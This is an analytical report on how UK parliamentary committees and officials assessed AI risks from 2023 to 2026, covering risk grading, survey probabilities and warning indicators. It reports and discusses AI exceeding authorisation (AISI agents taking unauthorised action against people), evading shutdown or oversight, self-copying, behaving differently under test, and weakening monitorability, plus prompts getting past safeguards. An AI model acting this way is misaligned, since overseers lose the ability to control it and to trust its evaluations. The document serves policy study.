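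Anley, whose firm NCC Group investigates many cyberattacks, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that the firm saw "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the incidents it handled. It had only anecdotal evidence from elsewhere of criminals using AI for voice cloning, fake emails and fake websites. The firm's experience is useful because it comes from real attacks, but an investigator may be unable to tell whether a well-written fraudulent email came from a person or a model.

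### Four security risks and their worst cases

In its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee identified four security risks for the next three years. It gave a "reasonable worst case" for each, which is a planning term for the worst outcome that is still plausible.

| Risk | Main figure in the report | Reasonable worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The WannaCry attack of 2017 affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts | Attackers use LLMs to infect more systems in critical public services or infrastructure |
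| Terrorism | Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021 | Attacks increase as a direct result of propaganda or weapons instructions from LLMs |
| Synthetic child abuse imagery | Child abuse imagery of all kinds appeared on a reported 255,000 web pages in a year | Illegal material becomes so widespread that police cannot cope |
| Disinformation | A campaign that once cost at least $10 million might now cost $1,000 | Interference undermines confidence in a national election, and people dispute the result for years |

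The first three figures show the size of existing problems rather than harm from AI. WannaCry and the deaths from terrorism both came before ChatGPT, WannaCry by five years, and the committee said that AI images were still a small share of all abuse imagery. To estimate what LLMs would add, the committee had to rely on examples and its witnesses' judgement.

The evidence was strongest for child sexual abuse imagery. In June 2023, researchers at Stanford and their colleagues predicted that within a year it would be much easier to generate sexual images indistinguishable from photographs. By October the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, said this was already happening. Offenders could download legal software and use it offline, where nobody would detect them. The committee feared that the police would find it harder to identify children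 who needed help, because they would first have to work out which images showed real children.

On terrorism, the committee cited a report by the European police agency Europol that LLMs were useful for propaganda, for example in translating it into many languages. It also described how, after someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model on the message board 4chan, users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded attempts to take them down. This shows how quickly people can adapt a model once they have its files. The committee did not link any attack to a chatbot.

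### The $1,000 disinformation campaign

The Lords report's figures for disinformation came from Lyric Jain, founder and chief executive of Logically, which sells services for detecting and countering it. Jain estimated that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent at least $10 million trying to influence the 2016 American election, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

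The transcript is less definite. Jain put the original cost at $10 million to $20 million and said that "experts believe" such campaigns could be replicated for about $1,000. He did not name the experts or explain their calculation. His company also had a commercial interest in the threat, since its customers included the British and American governments.

Another of Jain's answers casts doubt on the $1,000 estimate. He said that 60 to 80 per cent of the money in 2016 had gone on creating content and testing which messages worked with which audiences, and that AI could now automate this. Even if automation made that work free, the rest of a $10 million campaign would still cost at least $2 million, so the estimate is believable only for the text and images. The committee's wording, which refers to "materials", is more defensible than Jain's, but someone reading quickly could still conclude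 that anyone with $1,000 can do what the Russian agency did.

Cheap material still has to reach people and persuade them. Jain's comparison covers only production costs, so it doesn't show whether the 2016 campaign changed any votes or whether a thousand imitators would change more. It is good evidence that price no longer keeps amateurs out, and would be even if the true figure were $10,000 or $50,000.

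Jain's other statistic was closer to a measurement. His company had tried a random sample of disinformation prompts on public models, and 85 per cent got past the safeguards. He did not tell the peers how many prompts the company used or which models it tested. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said she was "extremely worried" about disinformation and wanted a public awareness campaign.

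### Existing crimes made easier

The committee concluded that LLMs would at first be a "force multiplier" for criminals, making existing crimes easier instead of creating new kinds. A fraudster who writes clumsy English can now send a fluent email, and someone who could run ten scams at once may be able to run a hundred. Blunsom, Anley, Jain and three regulators gave evidence to this effect, and the government's own assessment agreed. If they were right, the agencies that dealt with these crimes needed to be able to handle more cases, but ministers did not need to invent a new system, because the crimes were already illegal.

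The words "at first" matter because the finding depended on what models could do in 2023. It does not fit the agent incidents of 2026 well, since in several of them the operators were running tests and nobody was trying to commit a crime.

The committee rated the likely impact of the four risks as minor to moderate, meaning at most 200 deaths or damage in the hundreds of millions of pounds. "Moderate" sounds milder than it is, since a single attack at the top of that range would kill more than twice as many people as terrorists had killed in England and Wales in 18 years. The scale also measures only deaths, injuries and financial damage, so it leaves out the harm to a child whose photograph an offender turns into abuse imagery, or to a country whose people no longer trust its elections.

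Before publishing its report, the committee asked the government whether it was expanding its protections against these risks. The minister for AI replied on 16 January 2024 (Camrose, 2024, *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose*). According to the committee, he declined to say whether the work was growing but listed what was under way. On cyberattacks, he cited the National Cyber Strategy and research by AISI. On terrorism, he said the government was monitoring early experiments with generative AI. On abuse imagery, he cited the Online Safety Act, a 2021 strategy, investment in policing and a new central team looking at emerging technology. Those working on disinformation included a taskforce on defending democracy and an election unit.

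The list did not answer the committee's question. Carrying out a strategy from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, does not show how the government had responded to LLMs. The committee was worried about speed, because a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a police force may need years to change its systems. A minister might have good reason to keep operational details from criminals, but saying whether a team or its budget had grown would not usually help them. In its report the committee asked the government to work with industry to expand the existing protections quickly, and to publish its progress, particularly on disinformation before the coming election.

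### Human rights evidence in 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, returned to present harms in its September 2026 report, after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings. Witnesses described people using AI to make sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisons profiling inmates in ways that disproportionately affected black and minority ethnic people, and employers using systems that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Another concern was facial recognition cameras scanning people in public places without their consent. The committee had already written to ministers about facial recognition in December 2025, asking for clear legal limits on when police may put children on watchlists, according to MLex's *UK told to tighten facial recognition rules after committee calls for safeguards* (2025).

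Systems far from the frontier can do this kind of damage. Even quite simple software that profiles prisoners can affect how a prison treats someone. The evidence is therefore of little help in judging whether more capable models could cause a catastrophe, and a government that tested only the most capable models would miss many of the systems that witnesses complained about.

The committee also found that people often do not know that an organisation has used AI to make a decision about them, and that those who do know may be unable to find out how the system reached its result. Both groups are unlikely to complain or go to court, so official records of complaints will tend to understate the harm. Facial recognition was unusual because the police had paid for an independent test and published the results. Birtwistle had told MPs in 2023 that no law clearly required the police to do so.

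## Official risk assessments and the missing warning signs

Ministers and officials could in principle tell the committees things that no other witness knew, because they see secret intelligence and, by November 2023, several leading AI companies had promised to let the government examine their models. Yet much of the evidence officials gave Parliament that year was about how little anybody knew. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told peers that nobody could yet describe the steps leading to an AI catastrophe, so the government did not know which warning signs to watch for.

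### The government's papers of 2023

In the March 2023 white paper, ministers discussed extreme risks only briefly. They gave two examples of "high impact but low probability" risks: existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) and AI-related threats to biosecurity. A new central team would monitor such risks. Ministers did not say how low the probability was or over what period. "Low probability" could describe either one chance in 20 or one in a million, and a government that believed the first would spend far more on prevention.

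The government published three more papers on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. McLean told the Lords committee on 28 November that the main paper was "a sort of call to arms". She thought even more highly of its annex, which her staff at the Government Office for Science had written to set out each side's beliefs fairly.

In the annex, McLean's staff wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI if it was badly controlled or pursued unintended goals. They added that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. A model would have to gain some control over systems such as weapons or finance, then use them while defeating people's attempts to stop it. The staff also listed abilities that might raise the risk: acting autonomously, evading shutdown or copying itself, cooperating with other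 AI systems, behaving differently when tested, and improving itself.

"Too little evidence to rule out" and "low probability" are compatible, since nobody can rule out most unlikely events, though the first sounds more worrying. The list of abilities was more useful because researchers can test for those abilities.

The third paper covered generative AI (AI that produces text, images and similar material) only up to 2025, and officials were more definite about that shorter period. They expected the technology to amplify existing risks over the following 18 months more than it created new ones. They thought fraud, cyberattacks and other digital threats were most likely to do serious harm. Sunak said the government had taken the highly unusual step of publishing an assessment by the intelligence agencies. The published version gave the agencies' conclusions without the underlying intelligence.

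### Testimony and press remarks

Two of the best-known warnings from government advisers in 2023 came from a newspaper essay and a television interview, not from evidence to a committee. In its interim report, the Science Committee quoted Hogarth on "God-like AI" and Clifford on what models might be able to do within two years. Hogarth had used the phrase in a *Financial Times* essay in April, two months before Sunak put him in charge of the taskforce that became AISI. Clifford gave his interview in June but did not appear before the committee until November, so no MP had been able to ask him why he chose two years before the interim report came out. Readers who knew both men by their government titles could easily mistake the essay and interview for official assessments.

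Hogarth relied more on numbers when he testified to the Lords committee on 12 September 2023. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he thought AI was underhyped. He said the computing power available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years and might grow by as much as another factor of a million in the next ten. He also said investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion over a decade. Growth in computing power is a good reason to expect more capable models, but it does not show which abilities will appear or whether they will be dangerous.

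Hogarth also revealed that the government had little AI expertise. When he arrived that summer, DSIT had one researcher with a machine learning background, who had left a PhD to advise the secretary of state. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce had ten people with frontier expertise. Hogarth wanted them to test models independently because companies had been "marking their own homework".

Ministers relied heavily on outsiders when they called existential risk improbable in the white paper. Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Lords committee that the AI Council, a panel of outside experts, had been instrumental in producing it. Outsiders also influenced the later shift towards safety. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI's origins to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak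 recalled the three executives, who were well placed to know but were describing their own products, saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them.

McLean's predecessor, Patrick Vallance, told the Science Committee on 3 May 2023, shortly after leaving the post, that AI's effect on jobs could be as big as that of the Industrial Revolution. He thought the most immediate problem was AI's power to distort people's perception of the truth. He also sensibly asked what would happen when AI systems began to do things nobody expected, though this was not an estimate of how likely a disaster was.

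In the same interim report, the Science Committee cited Lord Sedwill, who had compared AI's effect on military doctrine to that of nuclear weapons. Sedwill had stopped being National Security Adviser in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. His experience made him a good judge of military doctrine but gave him no special knowledge of whether people could lose control of a frontier model.

Camrose told the Lords committee on 28 November that the government did not object in principle to new laws if knowledge and evidence supported them, but that for frontier AI such knowledge and evidence did not exist anywhere in the world. He also worried more about future models than existing ones, according to UK Parliament's transcript. He said the government would be very much in favour of open models if someone could freeze AI in its current state, but that the danger of their falling into the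 wrong hands would grow as they became more powerful.

Camrose did not say what evidence would be enough to justify a law. Without some agreement on that, a government can keep waiting while the danger grows, or act on a false alarm.

### McLean on pandemics and AI

McLean had appeared before the same peers an hour earlier. Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked her whether Britain had credible warning indicators for AI, like those for pandemics. "We cannot have those yet," McLean answered, because nobody had what she called an engineer's description of the route from the present to a catastrophe.

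McLean is a mathematical biologist who has studied how diseases spread. The day after officials reported a human case of swine flu in Britain, she said she could spell out in very specific detail what would have to happen for that case to become a pandemic. She did not list the stages, but epidemiologists know them well. First, someone catches the virus from a pig. Then someone who has not been near any pigs falls ill, which suggests that the virus can pass between people. If each patient infects more than one other person on average, the outbreak grows, and eventually other countries report cases. Doctors can detect each stage with laboratory tests or by tracing patients' contacts, so officials know roughly which stage an outbreak has reached.

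People could describe the chatbots of 2023 and imagine an AI disaster, but they did not agree on the stages between. McLean expected AISI to work out what might go wrong and how to measure it. She wanted properly designed experiments that other scientists could repeat, and said the field had no tradition of insisting on them.

McLean also compared AI with medicines, which doctors can use safely without always knowing why they work. Researchers try a new drug in a test tube, then usually in animals, and then in a very small number of people. AISI still had to invent equivalent tests for AI. McLean acknowledged that others had argued vigorously against using medicines as a model for regulating LLMs. One difficulty is that a drug has a fixed composition, while users can connect a model to new tools or, if it is open, train it further.

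McLean's comparison with pandemics also has a weakness. Scientists know the stages of a pandemic because they have studied several. Nobody has studied an AI catastrophe, so the missing description could mean that the danger is poorly understood or that there is no realistic route to it. She did not choose between these explanations. She told the peers that the government should hear from people who expected truly dreadful things and from people who saw no pathway to them. She added that opinions varied so much partly because there was little evidence.

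### What a warning indicator would be

A warning indicator is a measurement that people agree on before a crisis, with a threshold at which they will treat the danger as closer. For example, a company may use one AI agent to read another's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. In a safe test environment, researchers could have an agent attempt sabotage 100 times and count how many attempts the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 97 attempts by this year's model but only 80 by next year's, one safeguard against loss of control would be failing more often. The government and companies could agree beforehand that if the monitor caught fewer than 90, they would delay the model's release until developers had added other protections.

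Those scores are imaginary, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) does measure how easily monitors can catch misbehaving models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make such detection possible are weakening, based on tests of models before release. This is the kind of early sign that McLean said nobody had in 2023. To turn it into a full indicator, officials would still have to decide how much weakening is too much and what should happen when that point is reached.

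An AI indicator could also give false reassurance in ways that a flu test does not. Unlike a virus, a model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, as McLean's staff had warned in their annex. Developers might also train a model to pass a particular test without removing the underlying problem. For both reasons, officials would usually learn more from a bad result than from a good one.

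The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the lack of agreed indicators an "intelligence blind spot". Intelligence services can collect a lot of information and still miss a threat if they don't know which facts matter. For instance, an AISI tester might see an agent copy itself to another computer and have no agreed way to tell whether this was a step towards disaster.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee added that there was no cause for panic. When the Lords debated its report in November 2024, Lord Strasburger quoted the passage on the missing indicators and said that the committee's reassurance had done little to reassure him. His response was reasonable, because a government without indicators cannot take comfort from the absence of warnings. However, the committee could also draw on what researchers knew about the limits of existing models,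 and a gap in knowledge does not by itself make a disaster likely.

### The register, the taxonomy and the replies

A risk register lists things that could go wrong, with estimates of how likely each is and how much harm it would do. A risk taxonomy is an agreed way of naming and grouping the risks. Departments need a taxonomy to use a register properly, because otherwise one may record an AI-assisted attack on a hospital as a cyber risk while another records it as a health risk, and nobody knows whether the two entries refer to the same event.

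In November 2023 McLean told the Lords committee that the government had already published the register, and she was pretty sure that National Security Council staff who worked on resilience had written it. According to a correction added to the transcript as a footnote, the document was one of the papers issued before the summit, and DSIT planned to publish a register in 2024. Baroness Harding then asked whether the central risk team promised in the white paper existed, and McLean did not know.

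Camrose confirmed an hour later that the team existed within DSIT. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official responsible for AI regulation, said it included economists, lawyers, AI forecasters and people from regulators, and considered all AI risks, not just those from frontier models. She did not know its budget. The white paper had promised a register after about 12 months, around March 2024. It was a bad sign that the government's most senior scientist did not know who was responsible for the register or whether anyone had finished it.

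In its February 2024 report, the Lords committee asked AISI to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe that included warning indicators. It also asked the government to publish a taxonomy and register of AI risks, preferably in line with the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the National Risk Register. A few days later, the government announced that it would consult selected organisations about its AI risk register from the spring.

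The UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) appeared on 2 May. In a covering letter dated 17 April, Donelan (2024) agreed with the committee that LLMs would transform the world on a scale comparable to the internet. Later in May, at the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable unless mitigated. This was close to what the committee had wanted, except that each company would choose its own thresholds.

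By November 2024, Stowell was pleased that ministers had taken forward some of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's suggestions about the register, but she still asked for better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failure. She thought this was particularly important because developers were getting closer to building autonomous agents.

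Labour ministers were no more certain about the danger. In a 2025 letter about AISI, Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that nobody yet knew the full extent of those risks. In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about superintelligence in the House of Lords. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the reply was that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it, and that AISI was helping the government identify emerging risks.

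AISI had delivered part of what the peers wanted. It measured how quickly models were improving at hacking, which gave the government a trend to follow. In May 2026 it also published *Loss of Oversight*, a paper on how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate, which covers one part of a possible pathway to catastrophe. But nobody has agreed how long a hacking task a model must be able to complete before the government should act, so the trend cannot yet serve as a warning sign.

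The main problem that the taxonomy and indicators were meant to solve remained in November 2026, when the Business Committee's list of gaps began with missing definitions and thresholds. Osborne, who had told MPs in 2023 how weak AI systems then were, also saw a gap. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) wrote that researchers urgently needed better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI.

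### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

At the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Burnham read from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In it, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. They did not know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

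They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a further passage in which they wrote that existing safety techniques had significant limitations. They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

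The directors were most confident in their claim that AI was already speeding up AI development, which was supported by internal data Anthropic had given METR as well as by theory. They described their warning about oversight as a judgement about the future.

Some of this caution disappeared as the letter reached the public. In Byrne's transcript of the hearing, the remark that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" is Burnham's own comment, outside the quotation, but The Straits Times attributed it to AISI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham says that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" but does not mention that his advisers were highly uncertain.

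Burnham also gave the committee a statistic that resembles a warning indicator. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so MPs could not tell whether monthly reports had risen from two to 15 or from 200 to 1,500. The rise might also partly reflect greater awareness, since victims who have just read about AI attacks are more likely to suspect AI. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had forced services offline the week before. The prime minister's staff wrote that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, but the investigation was still under way.

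The white paper of 2023 described existential risk as improbable. The passages of the letter that Burnham read out are compatible with that view, since they warned of "potentially significant consequences for harm" but gave no probability of human extinction. But McLean's staff had listed self-improvement in 2023 as something future AI might do, and AISI's directors were now describing its possible early stages inside companies. Two other items on the list, autonomous action and cooperation between AI systems, had featured in the incidents of summer 2026.

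Officials' concerns about evidence had also changed. In 2023 Camrose wanted evidence of danger before he would support a law on frontier AI, but in 2026 AISI's directors were worried about the lack of evidence that safety techniques would work. If ministers share the directors' view, they may act without proof that a catastrophe is likely, much as regulators do in Russell's example of nuclear power. The directors still had no agreed threshold, although AISI plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

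### Secrecy and departmental interest

AISI's staff can run the same tests on several companies' models, some of them before release, and the intelligence agencies can see how criminals and hostile states are using AI. No academic witness could do both. Official assessments also make it harder for a government to claim later that nobody warned it, as Burnham could hardly do after reading out AISI's letter.

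But MPs and peers usually cannot check such an assessment. McLean told the Lords committee that work on what malicious people might do with AI would continue "behind wires", meaning in secret. There is good reason for secrecy, since a public list of the easiest ways to attack Britain would help attackers, but it also means that committees see only what ministers choose to release. Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter, and without his request the public might never have read it.

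Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned in general terms in his annual lecture that autonomous AI systems might evade human oversight and control. Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted the warning in a January 2026 debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. Because McCallum gave the warning in a lecture, where he did not have to take questions from a committee, peers could cite him but could not ask whether he was describing something MI5 had seen or something he thought possible.

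Officials do not always get access to new models either. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a September 2026 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Camrose told the Lords committee in 2023 that no Chinese company had signed the agreement with Britain on safety testing. AISI can download a Chinese open model once it is public, but any warning would then come too late to prevent its release.

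In 2023 one department, DSIT, was responsible for both promoting the AI industry and assessing its dangers. Ministers who hoped AI would make the country richer had a reason to describe its risks as manageable. Camrose regretted that the government's language so often leaned too far towards either innovation or safety. McLean's office had written five scenarios for AI in 2030, which she had tried out on senior civil servants. Her least favourite was the one in which AI disappointed.

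By late 2026 officials had more to gain from sounding worried. AISI exists to study dangerous AI, and the latest Budget had put £500 million towards work that included testing frontier models. Burnham was about to take over the G20 presidency and wanted its main achievement to be an international agreement on AI safety. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had also been Starmer's adviser on AI, so she was helping to assess the danger while advising the prime minister on how to respond. She told a reporter in May that what kept her up at night was how slowly governments moved compared with the technology. She may well be right, and both jobs let her see the problem up close, but a committee would also want to hear from someone outside AISI. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder.

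The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the Business Committee was then called, wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting the committee had requested in July. During those two months, AISI's agents took unauthorised action against real people.

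## Forecasts and the Lords committee's probability judgements

In 2023, ministers called existential risk improbable without saying how improbable. The Lords committee tried to be more precise in February 2024. It graded how much harm each kind of event might do and described in words how likely the worst events were within three years and, for existential risk, within ten. The three years are almost over, so people can now compare some of its judgements with what happened.

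### Grading the harm

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found little consistency in how others measured AI risk, so it used the five impact levels from the National Risk Register. The last column shows where it placed the risks from LLMs.

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic damage | Risks the committee placed here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | 1–17 | Millions of pounds | Cyberattack, terrorism, synthetic abuse imagery and disinformation, all rated "minor to moderate" |
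| Limited | 9–40 | 18–80 | Tens of millions | The same four |
| Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions | The same four |
| Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions | None |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions | Biological or chemical release, destructive cyber tools, infrastructure failure |

The table has no row for existential risk because the committee treated it separately. It said its grading was approximate and that it had not tried to repeat the government's full risk assessment.

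A cyberattack that killed 500 people or cost £3 billion would fall in the empty row. It would be worse than anything the committee expected in the near term but too small to count as one of its catastrophes, so the committee gave no view on how likely it was. This gap matters because nothing about the technology suggests that damage would jump straight from moderate to catastrophic.

The committee also defined catastrophe inconsistently. In its main discussion, an event could qualify through deaths, casualties "and/or" financial damage, but its conclusion referred to both thousands of British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. An epidemic that killed 1,500 people and cost £2 billion would meet the first definition but not the second. Fewer events meet the second definition, so a forecast that uses it should give a lower probability.

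The register assesses the impact of each risk and its likelihood, over two years for malicious acts and five years for accidents. The committee used a three-year period for both and chose its own terms for likelihood.

### What the judgements rest on

The committee concluded that catastrophes were "not likely within three years" but could not be ruled out, particularly as the abilities of next-generation models became clearer and open models spread. It attributed this view to the majority of its evidence. The footnote cites two answers from the September 2023 hearing, where Blunsom and Russell spoke, and written submissions from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, DSIT and the Royal Academy of Engineering.

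Companies that sold LLMs, or had invested heavily in them, wrote most of the submissions behind the committee's judgement. They also knew more than anyone else about the models due in the following year or two, which made them useful witnesses on a question about the next three years. The word "majority" implies that some witnesses disagreed, but the committee did not name them or report how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

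The committee judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade. Overall, it saw a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of such risks materialising. In its summary, it called wider concerns about existential risk exaggerated.

The committee based these statements on a short review of the evidence. It noted that no system capable of posing such a risk existed and that experts had reached no consensus on the long term. It cited Blunsom, Russell, and Bean and colleagues, along with Owen Larter of Microsoft, who expected AI safety to mature further. It then introduced its probabilities with the words "This indicates".

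None of the four statements the committee had just reported contained a probability. Blunsom and Bean's group had been discussing existing systems, and Larter's remark was about remedies. The committee's remaining evidence for its judgement about the next decade came mainly from Russell, who could not rule out superintelligence within 20 years, and from some surveys.

### Tracing the 10 per cent figure

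According to the committee, some surveys of "industry respondents" predicted a 10 per cent chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, while others thought such developments unlikely and were not concerned. The committee took both statements, with changes, from the UK government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper for the Bletchley summit.

The government had described surveys of published machine learning researchers, but the committee called the researchers industry respondents, which made them sound as if they had a commercial interest. In some of the surveys the median respondent gave a chance greater than 10 per cent, and the government noted that the surveys had critics. The committee left out the criticism and the words "greater than". The government had also written that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match human performance generally within 20 years,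 and the committee dropped the time limit.

A note in the government's paper identifies three surveys of researchers, published in 2018 and 2022, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents. The response rate was about one in five for the first two and 17 per cent for the third. The teams behind the first two surveys found no significant differences between people who replied and those who did not, but they could check only the characteristics they had data on. Researchers who consider human-level AI unrealistic may be less willing to answer a survey about when it will arrive.

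All the respondents had answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures were already old when the committee used them. In a similar survey in late 2023, AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the date respondents had given in 2022. But they gave a 50 per cent chance of machines taking over every occupation only by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question had a large effect on the answers.

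McLean's staff had warned about such problems in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the committee cited elsewhere in its report. They wrote that surveys of AI experts dated back to the early 1970s but used different questions and definitions, and that some had small samples or poor designs. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. When the staff put the question to experts directly, the answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

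To estimate the chance of extinction from even a perfect survey about human-level AI, the committee would have had to multiply the chance that such AI arrives by the chance that it then causes a global disaster. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent, the result is one per cent when the chance of disaster is also 10 per cent, and reaches 10 per cent only when disaster is certain. In the late 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their answers did not specify when this might happen.

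### Turning the words into percentages

British intelligence analysts attach percentages to words such as "highly likely". Defence Intelligence produces assessments for the armed forces and ministers. In a public note issued a year before the Lords report, it explained that it had developed a "yardstick" for matching words to percentages in the early 2000s, and that analysts across the intelligence community now used an updated version (Defence Intelligence, 2023). The percentages below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The last column gives examples of how the Lords committee used the same words.

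| Term | Approximate probability | Example from the Lords report |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Existential risk, with no period given |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Open models outclassing the best closed ones within three years |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Unexpected, game-changing leaps in capability |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Models gaining wider access to the internet |
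| Highly likely | 80–90% | No existential risk materialising within a decade |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | No existential risk materialising within three years |

Analysts leave gaps between the probability ranges to avoid a false impression of accuracy. They use words rather than numbers because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too exact.

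The committee named the source of its severity scale but did not mention the yardstick in its chapters on trends and risk. It probably had the yardstick in mind, because it used several of its terms, including "realistic possibility" and "remote chance", which are unusual in ordinary English. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, intelligence analysts should use the yardstick's language or explain any alternative. These standards did not bind a committee of peers, but an official who knew the yardstick would naturally apply its percentages to the report's probability terms.

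Doing so produces a contradiction. If it is 80 to 90 per cent likely that no existential risk will materialise within a decade, the chance that one will is what remains:

- 100 − 90 = 10 per cent at the lowest
- 100 − 80 = 20 per cent at the highest

On the yardstick, a "remote chance" is at most about five per cent. The committee gave no period for this judgement, so it presumably covers all future time, including the next decade. The chance that something ever happens cannot be smaller than the chance that it happens in the next ten years, yet the top of the committee's range for all time is half the bottom of its range for one decade.

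The three-year and ten-year judgements are consistent with each other, but the phrase "remote chance" does not fit them. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean about one per cent a year, or three per cent over three years, which is within the range for "almost certain" not to happen.

The members may have used "remote chance" to explain "non-zero" without thinking about percentages. The low figure fits the rest of the report better, since few people would call concern about a one in ten chance of global disaster exaggerated. It also fits the surveys, which can yield 10 per cent only if one assumes that human-level AI would almost certainly be disastrous. But the committee used "almost certain" for its three-year judgement and a weaker term for its ten-year one, so its members were evidently less sure about the longer period. A reader cannot tell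 whether they meant a chance of one per cent or 15 per cent.

McLean's staff had created a similar puzzle in their annex by writing that many experts thought an existential threat "highly unlikely". On the yardstick, that means 10 to 20 per cent, the same range that the committee's phrase about the decade implies. Many of those experts would probably have been surprised to see their opinion written as a one in ten chance.

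The committee called catastrophe "not likely", a phrase that is not on the yardstick. Read literally, it covers every probability below about 55 per cent. If the committee meant "unlikely", it put the chance at 25 to 35 per cent, which would have made a disaster with more than 1,000 British deaths one of the most urgent problems facing the government. The committee wrote that there was no cause for panic, so it probably meant something much lower.

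Intelligence analysts also say how much confidence they have in a judgement, which is separate from its probability. They rate their confidence high, moderate or low according to the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A well-studied risk and a barely understood one might both be given a five per cent chance, but new evidence is much more likely to change the second estimate. The committee gave no confidence ratings, but its judgement about the decade would surely have rated low, because it had little information and the technology was changing quickly.

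### Multiplying a small chance by billions of deaths

The difference between one per cent and 15 per cent is important because the possible toll is so large. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people. Its expected toll, meaning the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 600. Now suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills seven billion, roughly the committee's figure for a biological extinction event:

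- 0.3 × 2,000 = 600
- 0.001 × 7,000,000,000 = 7,000,000

The much less likely disaster has an expected death toll more than 11,000 times as high. The two expected tolls would be equal only if that disaster's probability fell to about one in 12 million. At five per cent, the top of the range for a "remote chance", its expected toll would be 350 million deaths. The committee listed the possible tolls, including estimates of two to five billion deaths in a nuclear war between superpowers, but did not multiply any by a probability.

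This calculation is hard to trust because nobody has measured the probability. Changing it from one in 1,000 to one in a million cuts the expected toll from seven million to 7,000. No available evidence could settle which probability is right, so the result largely reflects a guess. Anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can also use the method to justify almost any policy, and a government that acted on every one-in-a-million extinction scenario would neglect most of its other work.

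The sum also leaves out what a government can do about the danger. Hospitals know how to protect their computers, so spending on this will probably save some lives, while spending on preventing extinction may achieve nothing if nobody knows how it would happen. A fair comparison would measure how much each policy reduces the risk and count any harm it does, such as delaying a medical treatment that AI might have helped to find. Some people object on moral grounds to letting a tiny chance of a vast disaster outweigh deaths that are nearly certain.

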